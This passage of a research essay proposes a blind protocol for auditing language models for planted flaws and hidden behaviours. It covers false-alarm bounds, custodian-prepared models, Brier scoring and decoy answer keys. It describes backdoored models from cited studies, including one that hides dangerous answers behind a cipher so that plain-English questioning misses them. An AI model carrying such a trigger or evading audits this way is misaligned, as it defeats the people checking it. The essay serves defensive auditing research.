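A clean record on a few clean models is weak evidence. If an auditor raises no false alarms on *n* clean models, the highest false-alarm rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

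upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The limit is 78% for the two clean models in Treutlein and colleagues' audit, and it would be 26% for ten. An auditor would have to clear 59 clean models in a row to bring it down to 5%.

### A protocol for a blind audit

Several of these studies include safeguards that researchers could combine:

1. A custodian, who takes no part in the audit, prepares the models. She decides at random whether each one gets a flaw, and puts the clean ones through similar training without it. Some models of both kinds get harmless quirks.
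2. She tests the answer key before sealing it. Each flawed model should show its flaw, and the clean models should not.
3. The auditors learn the probability that a model is flawed, but not the nature of any flaw. They get no results until all the audits are over, and they report any leak.
4. For each model, the auditors file a probability that it is flawed and a short list of findings, with evidence and a confidence level for each.
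5. The custodian then reveals the general kind of threat. The auditors investigate further and file a second report, logging every change and the reason for it, as in linear sequential unmasking.
6. Separate graders match the findings to the key without knowing who filed them or which tools the auditors used.
7. The custodian discloses the key. Auditors can still add observations, but these go in a separate log and don't count towards the score.

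The random draw in the first step should be independent for each model. If auditors know that exactly two of five models are flawed, they can infer after finding two that the rest are clean. Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors to treat each record independently, but revealed the truth after every audit, so the auditors may have learned what kind of sabotage to expect.

The second step matters because a planted flaw may not take hold. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a preregistered check of 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. The other six may have a weaker form of the behaviour, but it would be unfair to simply mark an auditor wrong for not finding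 it.

A scoring rule can discourage the exaggeration that Taylor and colleagues suspected. The Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts, gives each model a penalty of

(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the auditor's probability that the model is flawed, and *y* is 1 if it is flawed and 0 if it is clean. An auditor who believes that the probability is 70% can expect a penalty of 0.21 if she reports 70%, and 0.25 if she reports 90%. Her best policy is to report what she believes.

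Graders who know the answer key may read a vague finding generously. The custodian can test for this by mixing in decoy keys that describe flaws the model doesn't have. If graders match a finding such as "the model is biased" to the decoys as readily as to the real key, that finding should earn no credit. AI graders need the same test, and they should not see earlier verdicts, which can mislead them. Scores should also take the auditors' confidence into account. Shenoy and colleagues gave full credit for a correct diagnosis even when the auditor thought it unlikely and listed wrong ones beside it.

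The separate log prevents hindsight from inflating the result. After their game, Taylor and colleagues tried more methods on the same models, and some of these methods looked promising. They warn that when people already know which models are flawed, their success is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won. None of these studies compared the whole protocol with a less careful audit, so it is unknown how much the protocol would improve accuracy.

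### What blinding costs

Blind audits are slow. Taylor and colleagues' blue team had 240 person-hours for five models and still misclassified three of them. Auditing clean models takes time that people could spend looking for real flaws, and few organisations could afford to have people audit 59 clean models. AI agents can do the repeated audits needed to estimate false-alarm rates, while people audit a smaller sample. But an agent's rates may not apply to people, so agents and people need separate scores.

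Blinding also excludes people with useful knowledge. The people who trained a model know its normal behaviour best, but they may also know what somebody planted in it. They can still help by preparing the clean models or by checking the auditors' findings after they are filed. Auditors' experience with other models is less of a problem. The researcher in Treutlein and colleagues' game does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, and that experience probably helped him decide which conversations to read.

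Hiding the threat from auditors can make some flaws almost impossible to find. One of Egler and colleagues' harmful models looked fairly safe when questioned in plain English but gave dangerous answers to questions written in a cipher. The auditing agent learned the cipher from the training data, and an auditor without that data would have had little chance of guessing it. Testers of Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed classifier similarly had to know that backgrounds might matter.

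An organisation can therefore use an unbriefed team to test how well its methods find unanticipated flaws, and a briefed team to check for known dangers using whatever details of the threat the team needs. The briefed team should also audit clean models, so that even auditors who know exactly which cipher to try don't know whether a given model will respond to it.
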